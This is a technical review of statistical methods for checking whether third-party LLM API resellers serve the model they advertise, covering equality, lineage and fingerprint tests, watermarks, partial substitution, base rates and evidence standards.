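If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference's own, so over many prompts the ranks spread evenly. A different model may choose words that the reference considers unlikely, and its ranks then pile up near 1. To measure the unevenness over n prompts, the auditor sorts the ranks from smallest, r₍₁₎, to largest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

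$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_{(j)} - \frac{j - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

The prompts can be ordinary user requests, so a provider would have trouble recognizing the audit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this test had more power than MMD for the same number of API calls, including against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B. However, the auditor must be able to compute the reference model's token probabilities, which in practice limits the test to models with published weights.

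Both tests can also react to harmless changes, such as a system prompt added by a reseller. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tried to avoid this by asking for facts at the edge of the reference's knowledge. Nearly every model gives the correct height of Everest, while a model asked about a very obscure hill may give a different figure each time. Between these extremes, there are facts on which a model repeats one answer, often a wrong one, that other models don't share. Wrong answers are as useful as right ones because the test measures agreement with the reference.

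Measurements on four models support the idea. The reference model repeated its recorded answers to such borderline questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. Questions about common facts worked less well because other models matched the reference model too often to tell them apart, up to 96% of the time. On very obscure facts, the reference model repeated its own answers less than half the time.

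The auditor first has the reference model propose facts with numerical values, and keeps those it repeats under different prompts and settings. The auditor then puts the questions to the reference again and counts how often it contradicts its recorded answers. From this count comes p₀, a cautious upper estimate of the reference's rate of self-contradiction. If the suspect contradicts k of n recorded answers, the test computes

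$$p = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_0),$$

and flags the endpoint if p is below 0.05. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, contradicted itself on 4.3% of its 681 questions. That gives a p₀ of roughly 6.4%, so an endpoint claiming to serve Opus would be flagged after contradicting about 8% of the answers.

Across 16 commercial endpoints, KBF detected all 155 cases where a cheaper model or one in the same price class was substituted, and it flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints. Fang and colleagues then varied the system prompt, temperature and supporting documents for five models. KBF detected all 60 substitutions, with no false positives in 30 trials. Model equality testing also detected all 60 but had false positives in 29 of the 30 trials. LLMmap, adapted to the task, detected 46 and had 19 false positives. An audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with KBF cost about $0.67 once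 the questions were ready.

The developers ran these comparisons themselves, and KBF solves an easier problem than testing whether P = Q, because it checks only whether the endpoint stays within the reference's normal variation on one kind of question. Fang and colleagues say that deployment changes such as quantization should not change the verdict, so a buyer who suspects a 4-bit copy would probably do better with the rank test.

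### Lineage testing

For lineage, the null hypothesis is that the suspect T is unrelated to a possible ancestor S. Both models may have changed their wording since they parted, so the tester looks for something that further training tends to leave alone. The usual procedure is to compute a similarity score A(S,T) and conclude that the models are related if

$$A(S,T) > \tau,$$

where the threshold τ is high enough that unrelated models rarely exceed it.

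Identification tools do poorly at tracing a model to its parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that LLMmap, tested on 22 models, ranked the true parent first for only five and in the top three for 11.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma* (a separate work from Krishna and Jain's study of the same name), use multiple-choice questions, which remove differences of style. They look for questions that the ancestor answers wrongly, since unrelated models often share the right answer. The ancestor must also keep to its wrong answer when the options change places, and prefer it by a clear margin. An unrelated model must seldom give the same one. The fingerprint consists of K = 40 such questions, each asked in C = 4 orders:

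$$A(S,T) = \frac{1}{KC}\sum_{q}\sum_{\pi}\mathbf{1}\left[d_T(q,\pi) = h_S(q)\right].$$

Here h_S(q) is the ancestor's usual answer to question q, and d_T(q,π) is the suspect's answer when the options are in order π. The score is the share of answers in which the suspect repeats the ancestor's mistake.

In an illustration with Qwen2.5 7B as the ancestor, its instruction-tuned descendant agreed with it on 39 of 40 selected questions. Qwen3 1.7B, which the researchers treat as unrelated despite the shared brand, agreed with it on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, with the threshold τ set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would exceed it, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs. The related pairs included distilled models, so a high score does not necessarily mean that weights passed from one model to the other. The researchers advise against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation.

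Stemma requires token probabilities from the ancestor but only text from the suspect. With both sets of weights, a tester can look inside the models. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way a model internally separates harmful requests from harmless ones. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. At layer ℓ, let μ_ℓ^h be the average of these lists over a set of harmful prompts and μ_ℓ^s the average over harmless ones. The refusal vector is the direction from one to the other:

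$$r_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^h - \mu_\ell^s}{\lVert \mu_\ell^h - \mu_\ell^s \rVert}.$$

Averaging over the middle layers and rescaling to length 1 gives a fingerprint f for each model. The score for two models S and T is the cosine similarity A(S,T) = f_S · f_T, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Independently trained models scored close to 0, as expected, because nothing makes separate training runs use the same internal coordinates. Quantized copies scored at least 0.97 against their originals, and merged models scored between 0.67 and 0.79. The method matched all 76 derived models in the main experiment to the right one of six families.

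The method is less reliable after drastic changes to a model. Removing a model's safety training lowered the similarity to about 0.5. In a separate comparison among descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, a pruned model, with many of its weights removed, scored only about 0.3 against its relatives. These figures are still well above those for unrelated models. *TokenPrint* (2026) takes a related approach that also requires the weights. It translates the model's internal state at four depths into the words the model would most likely produce from there, then compares the resulting word lists.

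Further training can also prevent a test that uses only outputs from identifying a model's ancestor. Nvidia documents that one of its Nemotron models derives from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found that its one-word answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. The same could happen with a model like Composer 2.5 if most of its training compute was really used after the Kimi base.

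### Tool calls as evidence

Text is often a weak signal when the suspect model is running an agent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentProv* that some production systems return only the tool call and discard the text around it. When there is text, the application's instructions may dictate its tone and format, and tool calls have to follow a fixed format. However, models differ in how they choose tools and handle errors, and an agent has to do both.

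AgentProv is an equality test on the choice of tools, and works like the calendar example above. Its prompts describe 20 situations in which several tools would do the job equally well. The tools appear in random order with descriptions of similar length, and the request doesn't favor any of them. The tester puts each situation to the reference and to the suspect 50 times, adds up the squared distances and runs a permutation test. (The published distances look tiny because the method divides every frequency by the number of situations. A gap of 0.72 in one of 20 situations adds only 0.72/20² = 0.0018.)

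AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 open models and never flagged a model as different when comparing it with itself. The two text tests, model equality testing and the rank test, also separated every pair, so tool choices had no advantage over text under clean conditions. The open models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but AgentProv also separated all 36 pairs of nine proprietary OpenAI models.

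The advantage appeared when Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to five of the open models without changing the weights. They tried a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. AgentProv flagged one of the 15 combinations of model and prompt (7%), while model equality testing flagged 10 (67%) and the rank test flagged eight (53%). With only the blank space added, model equality testing flagged three of the five models.

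Fifteen trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if they were independent, one false positive in 15 would be compatible with a true rate of around 30%. But the gap between the methods is large, and Fang and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion about model equality testing.

Every flag was a false positive if "source model" means the exact weights, but the text tests were correct if it means the serving configuration, because the added prompt had changed the output distribution. A customer who has paid for an endpoint with nothing added might find such a flag useful, but it would not prove that the reseller had swapped the model.

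Wang and colleagues also tried to fool their test by training a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The small model passed as the larger one in those situations but failed in 12 new ones, so keeping some situations private would help an auditor. The test still separated all 66 pairs among 12 models when random names replaced the real product names, so well-known names don't explain the differences between models.

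*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies models by their errors. Its prompts tell the agent to copy an awkward string, such as an identifier containing an invisible Unicode character, exactly into a tool call. Models divide text into tokens differently, and some tend to garble such a string. The tool then rejects the call, the harness returns the error message, and the model tries again. In one illustration, Llama 3 8B kept cutting the string short and failing, while Llama 3 70B more often escaped the offending character and succeeded.

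The method records the first outcome E and the sequence of repairs r₁, r₂ and so on. From earlier trials it estimates how likely each candidate M is to produce that record z:

$$P(z \mid M) = P(E \mid M)\, P(r_1 \mid E, M) \prod_{t \ge 2} P(r_t \mid r_{t-1}, E, M).$$

It then applies the likelihood rule for identification, with a correction so that long series of retries don't dominate the sum.

With 50 test strings, AgentTrace identified the right model in 96.0% of trials, even though the substitute models had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o. With 10 strings, it did so in 92.8%. A version that counted the repairs but ignored their order reached only 77.0%, so the order matters considerably. The first outcome alone gave 66.8%, about what one would get by always recognizing the family and then guessing between the two sizes of Llama or Qwen.

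The 96.0% applies to a narrow setting, with only six candidates: GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models, two Qwen 2.5 models and Mistral 7B. All are now old, and newer models may handle awkward strings better. Every model ran in the same harness, with the same tools and retry rules. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software that cleans up tool calls could hide the errors, and that a harness that stops after one failure would leave no repairs to observe.

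### What access each method needs

None of these methods requires the suspect's operator to cooperate, but they differ in what the tester must be able to obtain.

| Method | Purpose | From the candidates, reference or ancestor | From the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Identification | Text answers from every candidate | Text answers to about eight set queries |
| One-word answers | Identification, equality | Repeated one-word answers | The same, without prior reasoning |
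| Classifier on ordinary text | Identification | Many answers from every candidate | One answer, preferably long |
| AgentTrace | Identification | Tool calls by every candidate in the same harness | Tool calls, error messages and retries |
| Model equality testing | Equality | Repeated text answers | Repeated text answers |
| Rank test | Equality | A local copy with token probabilities | One text answer per prompt |
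| KBF | Equality | Text answers from the official API | Text answers |
| AgentProv | Equality | Tool calls from a local copy or the official API | Tool calls |
| Stemma | Lineage | Token probabilities | Text answers |
| Refusal vectors, TokenPrint | Lineage | Weights | Weights |

A customer checking a reseller's copy of a proprietary model can normally get only text and tool calls from the official API, which rules out the rank test and the lineage tests. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can't collect new samples from it, so a later audit would depend on stored answers.

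### Marks put in beforehand

A developer can make attribution easier by adding a mark. The two main kinds are watermarks in the text and fingerprints implanted in the model.

To watermark text, the host changes how the model draws its tokens. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into a favored part and the rest, and the host slightly raises the probability of the favored tokens. Readers shouldn't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is favored each time and g of the text's n tokens turn out to be favored, the evidence for the watermark is

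$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favored tokens. Finding 140 gives z ≈ 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance.

A watermark needs some freedom in the choice of words. Zhao and colleagues argue that watermarks therefore work poorly for agents, because altering the output probabilities can break the strict syntax that tools require. Watermarking can also confuse an audit, because an endpoint that serves the right weights with a watermark has a different output distribution from the reference. Gao and colleagues count this among the distortions their test should detect.

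An implanted fingerprint is a secret set of questions that the developer has trained the model to answer in particular ways, and the developer checks a suspect model by asking them. With a simple version, anyone could query a model, note some odd answers and claim to have planted them. *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) addresses this with Chain & Hash, which uses a cryptographic hash to bind the questions to their answers. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. *EverTracer* (2025) describes the scheme as in effect assigning each natural-language question a random answer token. A claimant therefore can't choose answers that a model already gives. If there were 256 possible answers, an unrelated model would match three of them by luck about once in 17 million tries.

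The developer includes many different instructions in the training so that the model still gives the secret answers when an operator adds instructions about style. Russinovich and colleagues report that the fingerprint survives later fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to remove it. Xu and Sheng got weaker results when they tried Chain & Hash on 48 fine-tuned, merged or otherwise modified models. The models gave the secret answers 58.3% of the time, while Xu and Sheng's own method, refusal vectors, identified the right model family every time. The two figures measure different things, and the refusal-vector method had the advantage of access to the weights.

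Either kind of mark requires the cooperation of whoever trains or runs the model. The developer has to put a fingerprint in the weights before releasing them, and the host has to add a watermark as it generates the text. The checker also needs the fingerprint's secret questions or the watermark's key. A customer who doubts a reseller usually has neither, and can't add a mark to a model that someone else has already released.

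## When an attribution is reliable enough to act on

How far a customer can trust a particular result depends first on the test's detection rate, which is the share of substituting endpoints it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of honest endpoints it flags by mistake. It also depends on how the test handles a model that nobody thought to include, whether the result still holds a few weeks later, and how well the test works against a provider trying to avoid detection. A test's accuracy in a laboratory experiment is therefore not enough to judge a particular result.

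### Base rates

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints. Fifty of them serve a cheaper model, 950 are honest, and the test catches all 50. The chance that a flagged endpoint really is substituting is

$$\Pr(\text{substitution} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f},$$

where π is the share of endpoints that substitute (here 5%), d the detection rate (here 100%) and f the false-positive rate.

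Now suppose every honest endpoint adds a system prompt. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, AgentProv had a false-positive rate of 7% with such prompts, and model equality testing had a rate of 67%. With AgentProv, the auditor flags about 67 honest endpoints along with the 50 guilty ones, so 43% of the flags are correct. With model equality testing, the auditor flags about 637 honest endpoints, and only 7% of the flags are correct.

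| False-positive rate | Correct flags if 5% of endpoints substitute | Correct flags if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 15% | 77% |
| 7% | 43% | 93% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |

The 30% row matters because AgentProv's true rate could be that high, given how few trials produced the 7% figure.

The assumption that every honest endpoint adds a prompt is pessimistic. Wang and colleagues compared token counts at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official template. If only 44% of honest endpoints set off the tests at the higher rates, and the rest did so 5% of the time, just under half of AgentProv's flags and about 14% of the flags from model equality testing would be correct.

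The last column of the table shows that a flag's reliability depends heavily on what the auditor knew beforehand. If a supplier charges a tenth of the official price and its answers have suddenly become worse, a customer might reasonably start from even odds that the supplier has substituted another model. A flag is then probably correct, even though the same flag would probably be wrong in a blind survey.

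### Partial substitution

A provider can also send only a fraction q of requests to a cheaper model. If P is the output distribution of the advertised model and R that of the substitute, the customer receives answers from

$$Q = (1-q)P + qR, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q - P = q\,(R - P).$$

Every difference between the endpoint and the reference shrinks by the factor q, including the MMD distance, so the squared distance that the test computes shrinks by q².

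In the example of the three calendar tools, if a provider diverts 10% of requests, the frequencies change from the reference's 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The squared distance from the reference is then 0.0072, compared with 0.72 when every request is diverted. With 50 choices from each endpoint, chance alone produces a squared distance of about 0.014. Chance differences shrink in proportion to the number of choices, so the tester needs about 5,000 from each endpoint, 100 times as many, to detect the substitution as clearly as a full one. In general, the number of queries needed grows as 1/q², where q is the fraction of requests diverted.

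Wang and colleagues tested AgentProv by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini for part of the traffic. AgentProv detected the substitution when the smaller model answered 60% of requests, but did not detect it at 50%.

Detection also depends on which model is substituted. Wu and colleagues mixed official answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from cheaper models and ran an accuracy test on the mixtures. When they replaced a quarter of the answers, the test flagged every mixture containing Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 4% of those containing GPT-6 Luna, whose knowledge is more recent than Astra's.

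### The case against software-only tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the main kinds of test on substitutions that are hard to notice. They trained classifiers to tell four models from their own 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier reaches about 98% on unrelated models. Rounding the weights barely changes a model's word probabilities, so a classifier has little to learn from. Model equality testing had some success with large models when the 8-bit copy gave every answer. When the copy gave only 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same rate at which the test flags an identical model.

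Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The same weights should produce the same numbers, but Cai and colleagues found small differences between types of chip and between programs for running models. They also tried greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling by always taking the most likely token. Across 100 queries, the outputs of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines. A tester therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and can miss a subtle substitution as a result. A provider can also decline to return log probabilities, as Anthropic did in March 2025.

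Cai and colleagues at first considered log probabilities the strongest software technique, but still not accurate enough. In the abstract of the conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they called software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and proposed trusted hardware instead.

### Later answers

Partial substitution has since become easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduced IRIS, a method that prompts an endpoint for short random strings. A classifier then picks out "tells," answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. If the advertised model produces a tell with probability a and the substitute with probability b, diverting a fraction q of requests to the substitute raises the rate of tells from a to a + q(b − a).

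The number of queries needed depends on a, the rate at which the advertised model produces a tell. If a is almost zero, a single tell is enough to detect the substitution. The chance of seeing none in m queries is about (1 − qb)^m, where q is the fraction of queries diverted and b is the substitute model's tell rate. With b = 0.5 and 10% diversion, 60 queries give a 95% chance of catching the provider, and the number needed grows only as 1/q. If honest endpoints produce tells fairly often, the auditor has to detect a small rise in an existing rate, and the number of queries grows as 1/q².

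The faster test requires more work on the reference, because the auditor must first establish that *a* is close to zero. The researchers calculate that, at a 5% false-positive rate, 1,000 reference answers can support an audit of at most 16 queries, and 10,000 can support an audit of at most 166. They used the slower test, which compares rates, for their large experiment.

That experiment mixed real answers from 17 commercial models, with 80 queries per audit:

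| Share of requests diverted | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The false-positive rate averaged 1.7%. If 50 of the 1,000 endpoints in the earlier example each diverted 10% of their requests, IRIS would flag about 15 of them and about 16 endpoints that diverted none, so about half the flags would be correct.

These averages leave out 54 of the 272 combinations of advertised model and substitute because the two models were too similar to judge. Many were close relatives, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, and a reseller trying to save money might well choose a close relative. A few combinations also had false-positive rates far above the average, including one at 55.7%. The worst cases arose when the sample of honest answers happened to contain no tells, so the test treated even a few later tells as suspicious. A more cautious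 calculation reduced the average false-positive rate to 0.65% and the worst case to 39%, but lowered detection at 30% diversion from 85% to 78%.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, dealt with harmless differences in settings as well. They count an endpoint as honest if it behaves like the advertised model under any of 16 to 19 configurations, which vary the temperature, the penalties for repetition, the system prompt and the precision of the weights. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and gives each answer from the endpoint a score,

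$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where s_t is how surprising token t is to the advertised model, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprise the model would expect at that point. A change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature until they average about zero. Answers from another model tend to stand out even then. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the allowed configurations would normally produce. In the experiments that limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

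The method's false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. With 10% of requests diverted and 200 queries, it detected at least 69% of substitutions in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of those the method detected nothing. Mei and colleagues also recalibrated model equality testing and the rank test to accept the same range of configurations. On short answers, neither test then detected any substitutions when 10% of requests were diverted, so a test can lose much of its power when it must accept ordinary differences in configuration.

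The results also depend on which configurations count as honest. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the method flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. Even with the full range of configurations, it flagged an endpoint that openly documents its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so the method can't check a reseller's Claude or GPT.

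These results address Cai and colleagues' concern about partial substitution by a clearly different model, which an auditor can now often detect for less than 16 cents in API charges. They are less useful for detecting quantization. Mei and colleagues treat 8-bit weights as legitimate, and their method usually accepts even 4-bit endpoints as genuine when the answers are short. IRIS is more sensitive. It told the two companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs hosting the same published model, which its developers attribute to differences in precision and low-level software. A determined provider can also adapt a cheaper model to pass the tests it knows about.

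### Closed and open candidate sets

Showing that an endpoint differs from the advertised model is easier than identifying the model it serves. Identification methods usually assume that the true source is on a list of candidate models (a closed set). Open-set methods can also conclude that the source is not on the list.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking whether a relay serves the model it advertises and, if it doesn't, naming the substitute. The auditor asks the relay five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compares the answers with stored ones from the official endpoint. For the four models whose costs the paper reports, an audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 and reaches the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. This check needs only the advertised model as a reference. To name the substitute, however,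 the method picks the most likely of the models registered in advance. The study covered 16 models, so if a relay served any other model, the method would still name one of those 16.

IRIS allows for models outside its library by leaving the substitute unnamed when the answers don't fit any stored profile well. In a test that removed each substitute from the library in turn, detection at 30% diversion fell only from 85% to 78%. But the check recognized just 19% of the missing model's answers as coming from outside the library, so an unlisted model would usually be mistaken for a listed one.

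A missing candidate also weakens any estimate of how much traffic the provider diverted. If f is the observed share of tells, the estimate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{f-a}{b-a}.$$

If the substitute is unlisted, b is unknown. The auditor can set b to 1, its highest possible value, but this gives only a lower bound on the true share. When the true share was 30%, the bound averaged 20%.

### How much evidence an action needs

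The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. If acting against an honest provider causes a loss L, and acting against a dishonest one brings a gain G, it makes sense to act when the probability of substitution is greater than

$$\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If a retest costs five cents and could save a customer $50, it is worth doing when the chance of substitution is above 0.1%, so almost any flag justifies one. But if a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, the accuser should be at least 90% sure.

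A retest helps most when chance caused the first flag. In the example with a 7% false-positive rate, a second flag would raise the probability of substitution from 43% to 91% if the errors were independent. If a hidden system prompt caused the first flag, it will probably cause the second too, and the probability stays near 43%. In that case, it is more useful to run a different kind of test or to compare the input-token counts that the endpoint and the official API report for the same request, since a difference can reveal an added prompt. The tester should also collect new reference answers, because after an update to the official model, a relay that serves it can fail against the old ones. Relays also change. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results had changed.

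A customer doesn't need proof that a supplier substituted another model before switching suppliers. If the customer wants the official model's behavior and the endpoint repeatedly behaves differently, that is a good reason to leave, whatever the cause. Asking the supplier first is still worthwhile, because the difference may come from a documented setting that the customer can turn off.

A public accusation should rest on at least two methods with different weaknesses, repeated on several dates, and the provider should have had a chance to reply. If the accuser names the substitute model, the method used to identify it should have allowed "none of these" as a result. Evidence from outside the outputs, such as the network traffic that linked Composer 2 to Kimi, is better still.

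In a US civil lawsuit, the claimant generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower threshold than 90% certainty. The claimant must also show what the contract promised, including whether it allowed fallbacks or lower precision, and what the provider served on the dates in dispute. If the disputed invoice is for August, a test run in October is weak evidence. A fraud claim usually also requires evidence of intent, which outputs can't provide. Statistical results may be most useful for persuading a court to order the provider to hand over its routing logs and bills from upstream suppliers.

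Careful researchers describe a result as "consistent with substitution" rather than as proof of it, because a hidden prompt, a changed setting or a search tool might also produce the observed difference. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, but only 6 when prompted to refuse questions it couldn't answer. Someone who saw only the lower score could easily have concluded that a weaker model was answering.

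Fang and colleagues describe a failed audit as "inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the tested conditions" and don't name the relays they tested. Wang and colleagues write that a rejection is "not proof of model substitution or provider misconduct." A finding that results are "consistent with" substitution is weak evidence on its own, because even an honest endpoint's results are usually consistent with a little substitution. It becomes informative when researchers also report how often honest endpoints give the same result and which other explanations they have ruled out.

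## Checking whether a third-party API serves the model it sells

A customer who buys Claude Opus 5 from a reseller expects Claude Opus 5 to answer. In their study of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues use "model provenance integrity" to mean the binding between the model a service advertises and the model that answers each request. A reseller breaks that binding by quietly serving a different model. Slow or incomplete answers don't necessarily mean it has done so, because overloaded servers can produce them while running the right model.

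The case for auditing resellers rests on four premises:

1. Buyers rely on the model's name.
2. The operator controls every field that buyers can see, so reading the response can't confirm the name.
3. An operator can make money by serving a cheaper model.
4. Comparing the endpoint with a trusted reference can reveal the substitution.

The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

### Reliance on the name

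Some of the best evidence that people buy model access based on the name alone comes from academic research. Zhang and colleagues found 2,113 papers with public code among those accepted at ICLR and ACL in 2024. Ninety-two of these projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other code that used these shadow APIs' addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. In each case the code kept the official model name and replaced only the official web address with the reseller's.

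An address in a paper's code doesn't prove that the published results came from that service, since authors may develop on one service and do their final runs on another. But anyone who did use these services had little besides the name to judge them by. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

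The API response itself is weak evidence of which model produced it. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported on 20 relays. One returned a dated version name for GPT-6 Astra in 101 of 185 responses and an undated name in the rest, but neither name established which model had answered. Token counts and account balances also come from the relay, so they aren't independent evidence either. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, which they also control.

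Still, an operator who could falsify every field may not bother to. Several of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported thousands more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which led the researchers to suspect hidden instructions.

### The incentive to substitute

A reseller can save a lot by serving a cheaper model than the one it sells. Input prices for the 16 models in the main experiment by Fang and colleagues ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens in March 2026. A reseller who charged for the most expensive model and served the cheapest would pay a hundredth of the expensive model's official input price. Miao and colleagues write that the risk of getting caught has historically been low.

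Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of saving by comparing services' prices with the models their endpoints resembled. One service sold GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini and seemed to serve Qwen2.5-7B. The first service also charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that endpoint resembled the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Saving money explains this case poorly, because at that markup the service would have made money whichever model answered.

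If resellers charge less because they substitute cheaper models, those with lower prices should fail more audits. Wu and colleagues tested this on their 20 relays, ten of which charged less than the official price for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, while the other ten charged the same or more. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official endpoint usually answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's accuracy with the official endpoint's.

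The researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which misses the usual 5% threshold. The real uncertainty is greater, because the relays were not a random sample and the researchers enlarged the sample after a pilot with cheap ones. A stricter count, which included only flags that held under four scoring methods, gave seven against one (p = 0.02). The researchers added this count after the main comparison had missed the threshold, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence.

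Fang and colleagues controlled better for seller and advertised model by comparing cheaper and more expensive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same seven platforms. The cheaper Opus failed on five platforms and the more expensive one on one. The cheaper Sonnet failed on two and the more expensive one on one. The sample is small, but the Opus result is what one would expect if some sellers cut costs on their cheapest tier.

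Zhang and colleagues, however, found no relationship between price and lost accuracy across 24 endpoints, and they say this refutes the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful. That conclusion is too strong, because with 24 endpoints at only three services, their analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Their practical advice is still sound, since both of the more expensive relays that Wu and colleagues flagged charged the official price.

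A low price can also have an innocent cause, such as a promotion or a cheaper kind of account with the provider. The incentive is a good reason to check a cheap relay, but it is weak evidence of what any particular relay does.

### What a comparison reveals

A comparison with a reference shows whether two endpoints behave differently. It usually can't show why, and this problem was already apparent in an early audit of commercial hosts. In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Because Meta had published the weights, the researchers could run the reference themselves. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from both a full-precision copy and a 16-bit copy, and 11 of the 31 failed. All four of Perplexity's endpoints were among them, while Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI had no failures. (One of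 the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper states that nobody shared the work with any of the companies before its release.)

Those Llama models are now old, but the results are just as hard to interpret today. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may have served another model, or the right weights at a lower temperature than requested. Its answers seemed less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature would explain.

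Caching can cause a similar false alarm. Fireworks, which had one flagged endpoint, disclosed that it used semantic caching, which can reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. An auditor who sends the same prompt many times may then keep getting the same answer, and a test of the output distribution will register a difference. Gao and colleagues couldn't tell whether caching caused the flag.

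#### Fingerprints that name a substitute

Evidence of substitution is stronger if the endpoint resembles a specific other model. Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran the LLMmap fingerprinting tool on eight models at each of three popular shadow APIs. The tool matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. The researchers call such a mismatch a "deceptive model claim", but they don't infer that the operator intended to deceive.

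Some of the 11 are doubtful. In four cases LLMmap named a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered: GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, and twice Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make those swaps.

The two endpoints that sold GPT-5 but resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A small open model could not have done that. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of the same problems. Either LLMmap was wrong, or the services sent the mathematics problems to a much stronger model than the one that answered the fingerprinting questions.

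The tool's error rate also matters. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 3% on three honest endpoints they had set up themselves. In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, an adapted version of LLMmap wrongly flagged five of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, it would wrongly flag seven or eight of 24.

Other matches are more convincing. At two services, the endpoint sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering. At one of them, accuracy on AIME was also 39 points below the official figure, which supports the fingerprint match. But DeepSeek was then using the two names for the same model with reasoning on and off, so that service may have been running the right weights with reasoning turned off.

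#### Poor answers from endpoints that passed

The largest loss of accuracy in the study occurred at endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while the endpoints at all three shadow APIs scored about 37%. LLMmap, the fingerprint test, still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money. However, a different Zhang and colleagues, who developed the IRIS test, point out that lower reasoning effort brings a reseller no extra profit when customers pay by the token. The three scores were also within a percentage point of one another, which would be unlikely if each business had made its own cuts. A shared upstream supplier or a flaw in how the researchers called all three services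 would better explain the similarity. The MedQA result is good evidence that something went wrong, but it does little to show that another model was answering.

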